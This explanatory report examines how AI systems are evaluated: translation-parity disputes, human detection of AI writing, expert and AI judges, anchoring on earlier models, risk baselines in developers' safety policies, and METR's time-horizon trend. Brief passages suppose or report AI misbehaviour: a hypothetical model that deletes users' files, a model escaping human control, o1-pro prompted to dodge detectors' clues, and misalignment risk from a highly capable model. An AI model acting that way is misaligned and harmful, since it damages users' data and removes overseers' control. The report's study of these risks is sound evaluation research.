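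The choice of test material had also favoured the machine. Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so it is easier to translate. On these sentences, Toral and colleagues found the machine slightly ahead of the human, but the difference was not significant.

Members of both groups later combined their results in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They found that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine's, and blamed the finding of parity on weaknesses in the accepted evaluation method. They also cite an earlier comparison across 11 languages in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did and corrected them less.

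These results concern a system from 2018 and are little evidence of how well current systems translate. The dispute is still instructive because Microsoft's researchers had followed their field's best practice. Scoring sentences separately works well enough when a system makes obvious mistakes in many of them. As translation improved, more of the remaining errors were ones this method could not detect. Machine and human translation then received equal scores, and nothing in those scores showed that the test was missing errors.

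### Readers who use AI for writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust…*, came closer to measuring the value of experience with AI systems. They hired nine freelancers. Five often used language models for writing, and four used them for other things or not at all. All nine read the same 60 articles. Half came from publications such as *Scientific American* and *The New York Times*, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other half using the same headlines.

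The frequent users recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The other four recognised 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, which is little better than guessing. Their confidence was nearly as high, at 4.0 on a five-point scale against 4.4 for the frequent users, so an organisation that chose its raters by confidence would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

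Judging by their explanations, the frequent users had learned which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. The others took any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought that people wrote more correctly than machines. Skill in English alone would not have corrected these beliefs, because they are about how AI systems write.

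However, the frequent users may have been better readers to begin with. After one of them did almost perfectly in a first trial, the researchers looked for four more people with similar backgrounds. People who use AI for editing and copywriting have practice in close reading as well as experience with AI. The study therefore compares people who had both with people who may have had neither, and only the explanations indicate that knowing the typical features of AI writing accounted for much of the difference.

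The five frequent users then judged four more batches of 60 articles. During the study OpenAI released o1-pro, a reasoning model of a kind that none of the five had used, so the researchers added it. For the last batch, the researchers gave o1-pro a list of the clues the readers had been using and told it to avoid them. The table gives the share of AI articles that each reader recognised.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding known clues |
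|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Four of the five readers did about as well on the new model, o1-pro, as on the old ones, but Reader 3 missed 25 of its 30 articles. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Reader 3's explanations never mentioned formality in the two previous batches, but two thirds of them did in the o1-pro batch. Reader 3 had apparently responded to the unfamiliar text by relying on a new, misleading clue.

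Reader 3 failed on o1-pro despite a strong earlier record. On the two previous batches, this reader had recognised an average of 97% of the AI articles without wrongly flagging any human ones. Reader 2, who had the weakest record on those batches, did well on o1-pro. A rater's record with earlier systems may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will judge the next one, although five readers are too few to establish this. The five readers' average confidence fell slightly, from about 4.4 to 4.2.

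Most of these readers' experience with other models transferred well to o1-pro, which is somewhat reassuring for evaluators who have worked only with a system's predecessors. But o1-pro's writing was less novel than its reasoning. Its articles had many features that the readers knew from other models, such as stock phrases and lists of exactly three things. A system whose output had none of those features would be a harder test.

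### Experts who disagree with one another

The readers in that study could be marked right or wrong because the researchers knew who had written each article. Many judgments about a new system have no known correct answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such judgment in *TASTE*, the choice between research proposals in AI safety. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

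Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was still about half afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance only where researchers reported strong confidence after the discussion, when it reached 68%. Among those judgments, it rose to 83% when the researcher's scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points, but only 18 comparisons met that condition.

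In this study, unlike in the detection experiments, strong confidence was a useful sign of agreement, at least after people had heard a colleague's objections. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so it is unknown whether the confident researchers were right.

Baig and colleagues also examined transcripts of the discussions to find out why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time or clearer writing could fix much of this. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that reading and discussion together took only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

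More time would do less to resolve the two largest sources of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how future AI systems would behave or how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they disagreed about how much weight to give a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. Suppose one researcher gives a proposal 5 because it is highly original, and another gives it 2 because they think it will probably fail. If both have read it carefully, both scores may be defensible, and the average of 3.5 would not represent either researcher's opinion.

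Evaluators of a first-of-its-kind system should expect many disagreements of this sort, because much of their work is predicting how something without precedent will behave. An organisation that keeps only the items its raters agree on will get tidier data, but it may be discarding the questions with the least evidence. It would learn more by asking raters to explain their scores. A rater who misread something can correct the score, but a difference in expectations reflects real uncertainty about the system and belongs in the evaluation's findings.

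### AI judges in place of missing experts

An organisation that lacks experienced people might ask an AI system to judge instead. Baig and colleagues tested this with 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a confident and clear preference. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, narrowly better than guessing. All the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

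With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ±10 percentage points, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. There were some signs that models might improve. Fable 5 scored 48% when it did little reasoning and 60% when it did the most, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. However, Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

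AI judges can also give inconsistent answers. When Baig and colleagues showed a model the same two proposals in the opposite order, the probability it gave to one of them shifted by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts tended to be less accurate. Reordering is therefore a useful check when no expert is available, because it needs no answer key. It can expose an unreliable judge, but a judge that passes may still be making the same mistake each time.

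Some of the errors were consistent in that way. The models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question behind it, but they did when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

*TASTE* measures whether a model shares the preferences of ten researchers. A model could in principle disagree with them and be right, but an organisation would need some other reason to believe the model was right, since agreement with experts is usually its only evidence that an AI judge can be trusted.

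In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 105 researchers compare literature reviews on topics within their own expertise, without knowing which reviews were by people and which by AI systems. The researchers made about 3,000 judgments. The correlation between their ranking of the systems and rankings by AI judges was only about 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The AI judges disagreed most with the experts on qualities such as how well a review organised its field and whether it suggested worthwhile research.

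The researchers then built another AI judge that used examples of the experts' decisions. Its correlation with the experts' ranking of overall usefulness was about 0.79, comparable to the consistency between experts. This approach could extend a small number of expert judgments to many more outputs, but experts have not yet made those judgments for a system unlike any before it. Examples from older systems could lead the AI judge to rely on the same outdated clues that misled the readers of GPT-3.

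### Why more raters do not remove a shared error

Novices are easier to find than experts, so an organisation may hope to make up in numbers what its raters lack in experience. Averaging does reduce error when raters make different mistakes. Suppose n raters each score a system, each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of their average score is then

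σ² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

If the raters were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of raters, meaning the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise, is therefore

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 16 raters with a correlation of 0.5, this is 16/8.5, or about 1.9. The table gives the effective number for other cases.

| Actual raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
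|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |

The effective number of raters cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when the correlation is 0.5, however many raters the organisation adds. If a single rater is typically off by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average of 16 independent raters is typically off by 2.5 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 16 raters is typically off by 7.3 points, and the average of a thousand by 7.1.

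The correlation of 0.5 is assumed for illustration. To estimate the real one, an evaluator needs items whose correct ratings are known, and a new system has few of those. Raters who learned what to look for from the same older models probably make many of the same mistakes, but it is hard to know beforehand how large the effect is.

The formula is also too optimistic when all raters lean the same way. It treats their errors as averaging zero over many items, whereas the participants who read GPT-3's texts recognised only about 36% of them. Suppose that independent raters each have a 36% chance of recognising any given machine-written text. The majority in a group of five would recognise it about 25% of the time, less often than a single rater. In a group of 101 the figure is below 1%, so adding raters here makes the majority verdict more consistent but less accurate.

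Those participants' chance-corrected agreement about which passages were machine-written was close to zero, but they shared a tendency to mistake machine text for human text. Low agreement between raters therefore does not rule out a shared error, and a majority vote would have strengthened this one instead of cancelling it out.

The five frequent AI users in the study by Russell and colleagues looked for different things, which gave them an advantage. One noticed the names that AI gave to invented people, another how the article flowed, and another whether quotations sounded natural. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Reader 3 failed on o1-pro's articles by trusting slang and contractions as signs of a human author, but the majority verdict stayed accurate because the other four did not trust them. If two more readers had made the same mistake, the majority could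 have missed most of o1-pro's articles. An additional rater therefore helps most when they notice something the others overlook.

Crowds have often matched experts. In 2009 Chris Callison-Burch found that the combined ratings of bilingual crowd workers were very similar to those of experts in machine translation. Yvette Graham and colleagues concluded in 2017 that crowds can do similarly well if researchers screen out careless work. When anyone who knows both languages can see the errors in a translation, raters make mistakes mainly through haste and inattention. Those mistakes are largely independent, so averaging removes them.

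Läubli and colleagues doubt that this result holds for newer translation systems, whose greater fluency makes errors harder to spot. They also note that the "experts" the crowd had matched were developers of translation software, who may not have been expert translators. A crowd that has passed such a comparison can become inadequate when a better system arrives, even if its members are as careful as before.

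Some judgments don't have this problem. A crowd can judge well whether a generated picture shows the dog the user asked for, however new the system is, because raters only need to know what a dog looks like.

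## Anchoring: experiments on judges and the use of earlier models as the yardstick

Evaluators usually have no outside standard for judging a new AI system's ability or risk, so they tend to compare the system with the last one they knew. Psychologists have long studied how a starting value or an earlier example distorts a later judgment. Several AI companies have written comparisons with earlier or rival models into their safety policies.

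### Estimates that stay close to a starting value

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or earlier example on a later judgment. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the best-known experiment. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Repetitions in university classrooms have also found a smaller effect.

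Psychologists often measure an anchor's strength by dividing the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors. Here that is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 36%. The result would be 0% if people ignored the wheel and 100% if they repeated its number.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards too little. An evaluator who forms an opinion from a new model's first few test results could make a similar mistake.

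Expertise gives limited protection against anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale told estate agents different asking prices for the same real house, then had them inspect it and estimate its value. The agents' estimates differed by about 41% of the gap between the asking prices, compared with 48% for business students with no experience of the trade. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, while the agents denied it.

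Unlike a wheel of fortune, an earlier model provides real information about the new one. If most new models are slightly better than their predecessors, an evaluator should start from the predecessor's results, and forecasters who stay close to past trends may be right to do so. The error is adjusting too little when the new evidence is strong. A rating close to the old model's therefore does not prove anchoring, because an unbiased evaluator might have given the same rating.

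### Judging a system alone or beside another

An evaluator could try to avoid anchoring by looking at the new system alone, but this creates a different problem. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary for between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw and priced both, and the rest saw and priced only one. The table gives the average prices they offered.

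| Students | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both dictionaries | $19 | $27 |
| Saw only one | $24 | $20 |

Students who saw both dictionaries would pay more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the undamaged dictionary would pay more. That $4 difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the overall reversal between the two ways of judging was highly significant.

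Hsee argues that most students had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. A student who saw only one dictionary therefore judged it mainly by its cover. Students who saw both could compare the numbers of entries and tell whether 10,000 was a lot.

To test this explanation, Hsee asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who would use a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate rated how well they understood the grade average at 3.7 and the number of programs at 2.1, on a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). As predicted, these students offered more to the candidate with better grades, while students who saw both tended to offer more to the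 experienced one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with similar reversals and explained them in the same way.

These students weren't judging AI systems, but the explanation should apply to such judgments too. Suppose a new model finds 31 unknown flaws in a web browser and describes them in a clear, courteous report. A reader who doesn't know whether 31 is a lot can still see that the report is well written, and will probably rate the model largely on that. If the reader also sees a report in which the previous model found two flaws, the number of flaws will matter most to the rating.

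Judging side by side therefore helps most with the unfamiliar measures on which a new system is likely to stand out, but only for qualities that the reader can compare. If the new model coordinates a hundred copies of itself and the old one could not, the reader cannot use the old report to judge how well the new model does it. The older model also becomes an anchor, so its level affects the new model's rating.

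### How judges set a scale as they go

A rating scale from 0 to 100 has no fixed meaning until a judge decides what counts as a 0 and what counts as a 100. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, which holds that people decide this from the cases they have seen. Their rating of a case depends on where it lies between the lowest and highest cases (its range value, R) and on the share of the other cases that rank below it (its frequency value, F):

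J = w · R + (1 − w) · F

R is (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min), where s is the strength of the case. F is (rank − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of cases and the weakest case has rank 1. The weight w is often close to one half.

The formula can be applied to five invented models with abilities of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 in some objective unit. A sixth model with an ability of 180 then appears. With w at one half, the theory predicts these ratings on a 100-point scale:

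| Ability | Rating before the sixth model | Rating after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | 26 |
| 60 | 100 | 53 |
| 180 | – | 100 |

The new model is three times as able as the old leader, yet it gets the same rating of 100 that the leader got earlier. Someone comparing the two records would see no progress. The ratings are comparable only if the evaluators rate the older models again.

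Parducci found the same dependence in moral judgments. Students rated a misdeed more leniently when it appeared in a list of mostly worse misdeeds. By analogy, an evaluator who has just read transcripts of a reckless model may be too lenient with one that is merely careless.

A judge at the start of a series has seen too few cases to set a scale. Christian Unkelbach and colleagues argue that such judges avoid extreme ratings because full marks for the first performance would leave no higher mark for a better one. In 2008 Unkelbach and Daniel Memmert reported that referees in Germany's top football league showed fewer yellow cards early in a match than chance would predict. Referees might do this to keep a match calm, so the researchers also showed referees film of fouls. Those who saw the fouls in the context of a match gave fewer yellow cards than those who saw the same fouls in random order.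 In later experiments on series of performances, Unkelbach and colleagues found that judges rated good performances lower, and bad ones higher, when they came early in the series.

This matters for a first-of-its-kind system because it may be the first in a series. An evaluator might call it "fairly capable" or "moderately risky" to leave room for later models, even if it deserves an extreme rating. Competition judges can avoid this by watching every performance before scoring any, but evaluators have to rate the system before the later models exist.

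Order also matters in the crowd work that AI developers often use. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) examined three sets of crowdsourced labels and ratings and found that workers' answers depended on the item they had just seen. A poor item could lower or raise the next item's score. If every worker sees the items in the same order, their errors on a given item may all be in the same direction, and averaging will not remove them. Giving each worker a different random order spreads the effect across items.

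### Pulled towards the old model or pushed away from it

Psychologists call it assimilation when an earlier case pulls a judgment towards itself, as the wheel of fortune did, and contrast when the earlier case pushes the judgment away, as the worse misdeeds did for Parducci's students. If evaluators rate a model after a weaker one, assimilation would make their rating too low and contrast would make it too high.

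If T is the rating the new model deserves and P is the rating of its predecessor, a simple way to write both is

J = T + k · (P − T),

where k is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. For a predecessor at 40 and a new model that deserves 80, a k of 0.25 gives 70 and a k of −0.25 gives 90. Assimilation therefore makes evaluators underrate the new model's ability, and contrast makes them overrate it. The same errors are possible for safety. If the predecessor often deleted users' files and the new model does so rarely, assimilation makes the new model look worse than it is, while contrast makes it look safer than it is.

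The error grows with the distance between the models, so if k stays the same, a large jump in ability should produce a larger error than a small one. But k may change. The psychologist Thomas Mussweiler has argued that people tend to assimilate two cases when they start by looking for similarities, and to contrast them when they start by looking for differences. A developer may thus encourage assimilation by presenting a model as the next version of a familiar product, or contrast by presenting it as a breakthrough.

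The form of the question probably matters too. When people estimate a quantity, they often move toward the anchor (assimilation). When they choose a word or a point on a loosely defined scale, it is common for them to move away from it (contrast). If the last model could work unattended for 5 hours, an evaluator might estimate 12 hours for a new model that can work for 20, and also call it "extraordinary" when a specialist would call it competent. An organisation that asked only one of these questions would see only one of the errors. It also could not correct its ratings by a fixed amount unless it knew which effect had influenced them.

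### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Companies often deliberately choose an earlier system as a yardstick. Many assess marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 review of developers' safety policies, separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The review found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

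The result can depend on the choice of baseline. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much a model helps people do harm by dividing their performance with the model by their performance with conventional tools such as web search. If people complete 10% of a hazardous task with web search, 40% with last year's model and 44% with the new one, the ratio is 4.4 against web search but only 1.1 against last year's model. A reader who sees only the second figure might conclude that the new model is harmless. Vaccaro and colleagues add that red-teaming reports rarely include measurements of what people could do with conventional tools.

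A pre-AI baseline is little help for some risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates and case studies to estimate what the risk of cyberattacks would be without language models, but notes that a loss of control over AI has no such baseline. That risk would not exist without AI, so all of it is marginal risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used 2023 as a fixed baseline. It set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To assess this, the company compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using online resources from 2023. It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. In a note, Anthropic said it wanted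 to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating, and conceded that the comparison was hard to make in practice. It probably gets harder every year, because participants who have not learned from newer AI systems become harder to find.

The policy also contained a post-AI comparison. If another developer passed one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London non-profit, examined such provisions. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.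 OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards only if it kept them stronger than the other developer's and publicly acknowledged the change.

Williams and colleagues accept the intuition behind these provisions, that strict protection on a model may achieve little if criminals can already use an equally able model without it. But they doubt that a company could establish that criminals have such an alternative, because it would have to judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside. Even a company's own model can be hard to judge. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection before it had determined whether the model needed it. For the argument to hold, criminals would also have to know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both together.

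The intuition doesn't hold at all for some other harms. If a model gives dangerous health advice, a second model that gives the same advice exposes more people to it. And if one unprotected model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having two such models could double that chance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains both kinds of comparison. Its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons is set relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It also allows Anthropic to argue that its systems add relatively little to the risks posed by others. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to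 the total.

### How small increases add up

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large cumulative change. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 5% over the previous one, the final risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times what it was at the start.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
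| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 5% | 108% |

An evaluator who compares each model only with the previous one reports a 5% increase every time. After ten models, these increases compound to about 63%, but no individual report includes the total. Anyone who would have rejected a single 63% increase should want to know about it. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the 2025 review of baselines warns that each model may look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

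Measurement error makes this worse. If evaluators cannot detect an increase smaller than 10%, they could honestly report "no meaningful change" for ten successive models while the risk grew by almost 160%. Anchoring could add to the problem, because an evaluator whose judgment of each model is pulled toward the previous one will underestimate each increase.

The percentages are also hard to interpret without the starting level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A 63% increase raises a one-in-a-million risk to 1.6 in a million, which may not matter, but it raises a 5% risk to about 8%.

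Evaluators can limit the drift while still comparing new models with earlier ones. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had comprehensively tested, which was not necessarily the last one released. One trigger for new comprehensive tests was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If each release used 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth release after a full test would exceed that threshold, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. No release would reach it if compared only with its immediate predecessor. The rule limits drift between full tests, but those tests still need a fixed standard of their own.

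### The case for relative judgments

People are much better at relative judgments than absolute ones, which is a strong argument for relying on them. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which listeners heard single tones and had to identify each pitch from a set they had learned. Most could manage only about six pitches without mistakes, although people can distinguish far more when they hear two tones in succession. Hsee's students likewise took the number of entries in a dictionary into account only when they had another dictionary to compare it with.

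Williams and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators may be able to establish that one model gives an attacker more help than another, even when they cannot estimate the absolute probability of a catastrophe. Two teams could disagree about whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million but agree that the new model has doubled it. Regulators in other industries also use comparisons. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

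These arguments support comparing models, but not changing the comparison model at every release. A railway regulator keeps risk from rising by requiring each new signalling system to be at least as safe as the old one, but if a developer accepts a small increase in risk at each release, the increases add up. Evaluators could avoid this drift by comparing every new model directly with one fixed older model. However, a model from 2023 may score close to zero on any test that is hard enough for a model from 2026, so the comparison would show only that the new model is much better.

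An evaluator who only compares a new model's behaviour with that of earlier models can also miss an increase in risk. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview better aligned than any model it had trained before, by essentially all available measures. But it judged the overall risk from misalignment to be higher than for earlier models, though still very low, partly because the model was so capable that its rare misbehaviour could do more harm.

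### How far the evidence reaches AI evaluators

Companies use earlier models as a yardstick. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with prior Anthropic models as one of four arguments that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in its newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Such a change would weaken the argument from experience. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest predicting a model's potential for harm from data on older models, but only for minor new versions and with human trials as spot checks. Both are reasoned uses of past evidence, and neither shows that anyone gave the older models too much weight.

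There appears to be no direct evidence that professional AI evaluators anchor in the way laboratory participants do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* comes closest to testing this. In that study, a cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities without being told that three of them, and the reasons given for them, had been falsified. Such a check can catch a reviewer who approves figures without scrutiny. But with one reviewer and three false figures, it cannot measure how far a typical expert's estimate moves towards a number someone else supplied.

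Researchers could easily run a proper test. They could randomly split evaluators into two groups, show one group a weak earlier model and the other a strong one, and then give both groups the same transcripts from a new model. If the ratings differed, the earlier model must have influenced them, and the direction of the difference would show whether assimilation or contrast was stronger. Evaluators would need to rate the model in both numbers and words, since the two might move in opposite directions. The same design could test whether a figure mentioned in a staff survey, such as the one Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, influences the answers.

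Until someone runs such a test, the estate agents are probably the closest comparison, because they were professionals doing a familiar task with plenty of information. They may have been harder to influence than AI evaluators, who often have less information. But evaluators work for weeks, often in teams and with computer-scored test results, which could weaken an anchor's effect. The size of the effect in real evaluations is therefore unknown. It is likely to be smallest where a machine can check the answer, and larger where the evaluator has to estimate a probability or choose an adjective.

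## Track records: trends and forecasts used in place of a baseline

An evaluator who distrusts a comparison with the last model can instead use the trend across earlier models to predict how the new one will perform, and use that prediction in place of the missing baseline. The prediction is useful only if the measurements behind the trend are sound and the new model continues the trend. Anthropic relied partly on such trends when it judged Mythos Preview. The best-known example is METR's record of time horizons.

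### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR published the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks took anywhere from seconds, for picking out which of four files is a shell script, to a day or more.

The researchers then timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

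Each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every run as a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h and β are the values that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.

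The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025), doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The length of task that models complete 80% of the time was four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds, on average, about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than they do. Its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

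The two hours are also how long a newcomer would take. When METR had outside contractors fix faults in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

### Why the estimate loosens near the top of the test

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR's task set had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

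To locate the point where success falls to 50%, evaluators need plenty of tasks on both sides of it. If the model fails few tasks, they have to infer the point from the shape of the curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of twenty eight-hour tasks, and the test contains nothing longer. With twenty tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Solving the formula for h gives

h = 8 × 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β).

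| True success rate on eight-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 70% | 14 hours | 21 hours |
| 90% | 37 hours | 101 hours |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic, because it makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The uncertainty extends further above the estimate than below it, as it did for Opus 4.6, whose upper limit was more than five times the estimate and whose lower limit was a little under half of it. Tasks of 30 or 60 hours would narrow the range, but METR's set had none longer than 30 hours.

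In this region, better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon. In a study of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes a similar effect in which better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

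A few tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the tasks were public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few research engineering tasks that the model did unusually well on. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

Human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, including 31 of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of those 31. METR later found that 80% of its estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. The highest estimates are also the most likely to be too high, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, but METR could not rule out a correction of zero or of 60%.

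In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The measure was therefore becoming less reliable just as evaluators faced a model that was new in some respects.

### Longer tasks and METR's November update

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks and time people on them. Timing specialists on 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two attempts per task, would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of work. That is 80 working weeks for one person and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

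This estimate may be too low, because failed attempts do not count towards a task's length. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. At that rate, two successes per task would require almost four attempts, and up to about 6,200 hours if people who failed worked as long as those who succeeded. Many people can work in parallel, but recruiting and checking them takes time, and the models improve in the meantime.

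In November 2026, METR released a new set of tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks whose answers can be checked, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

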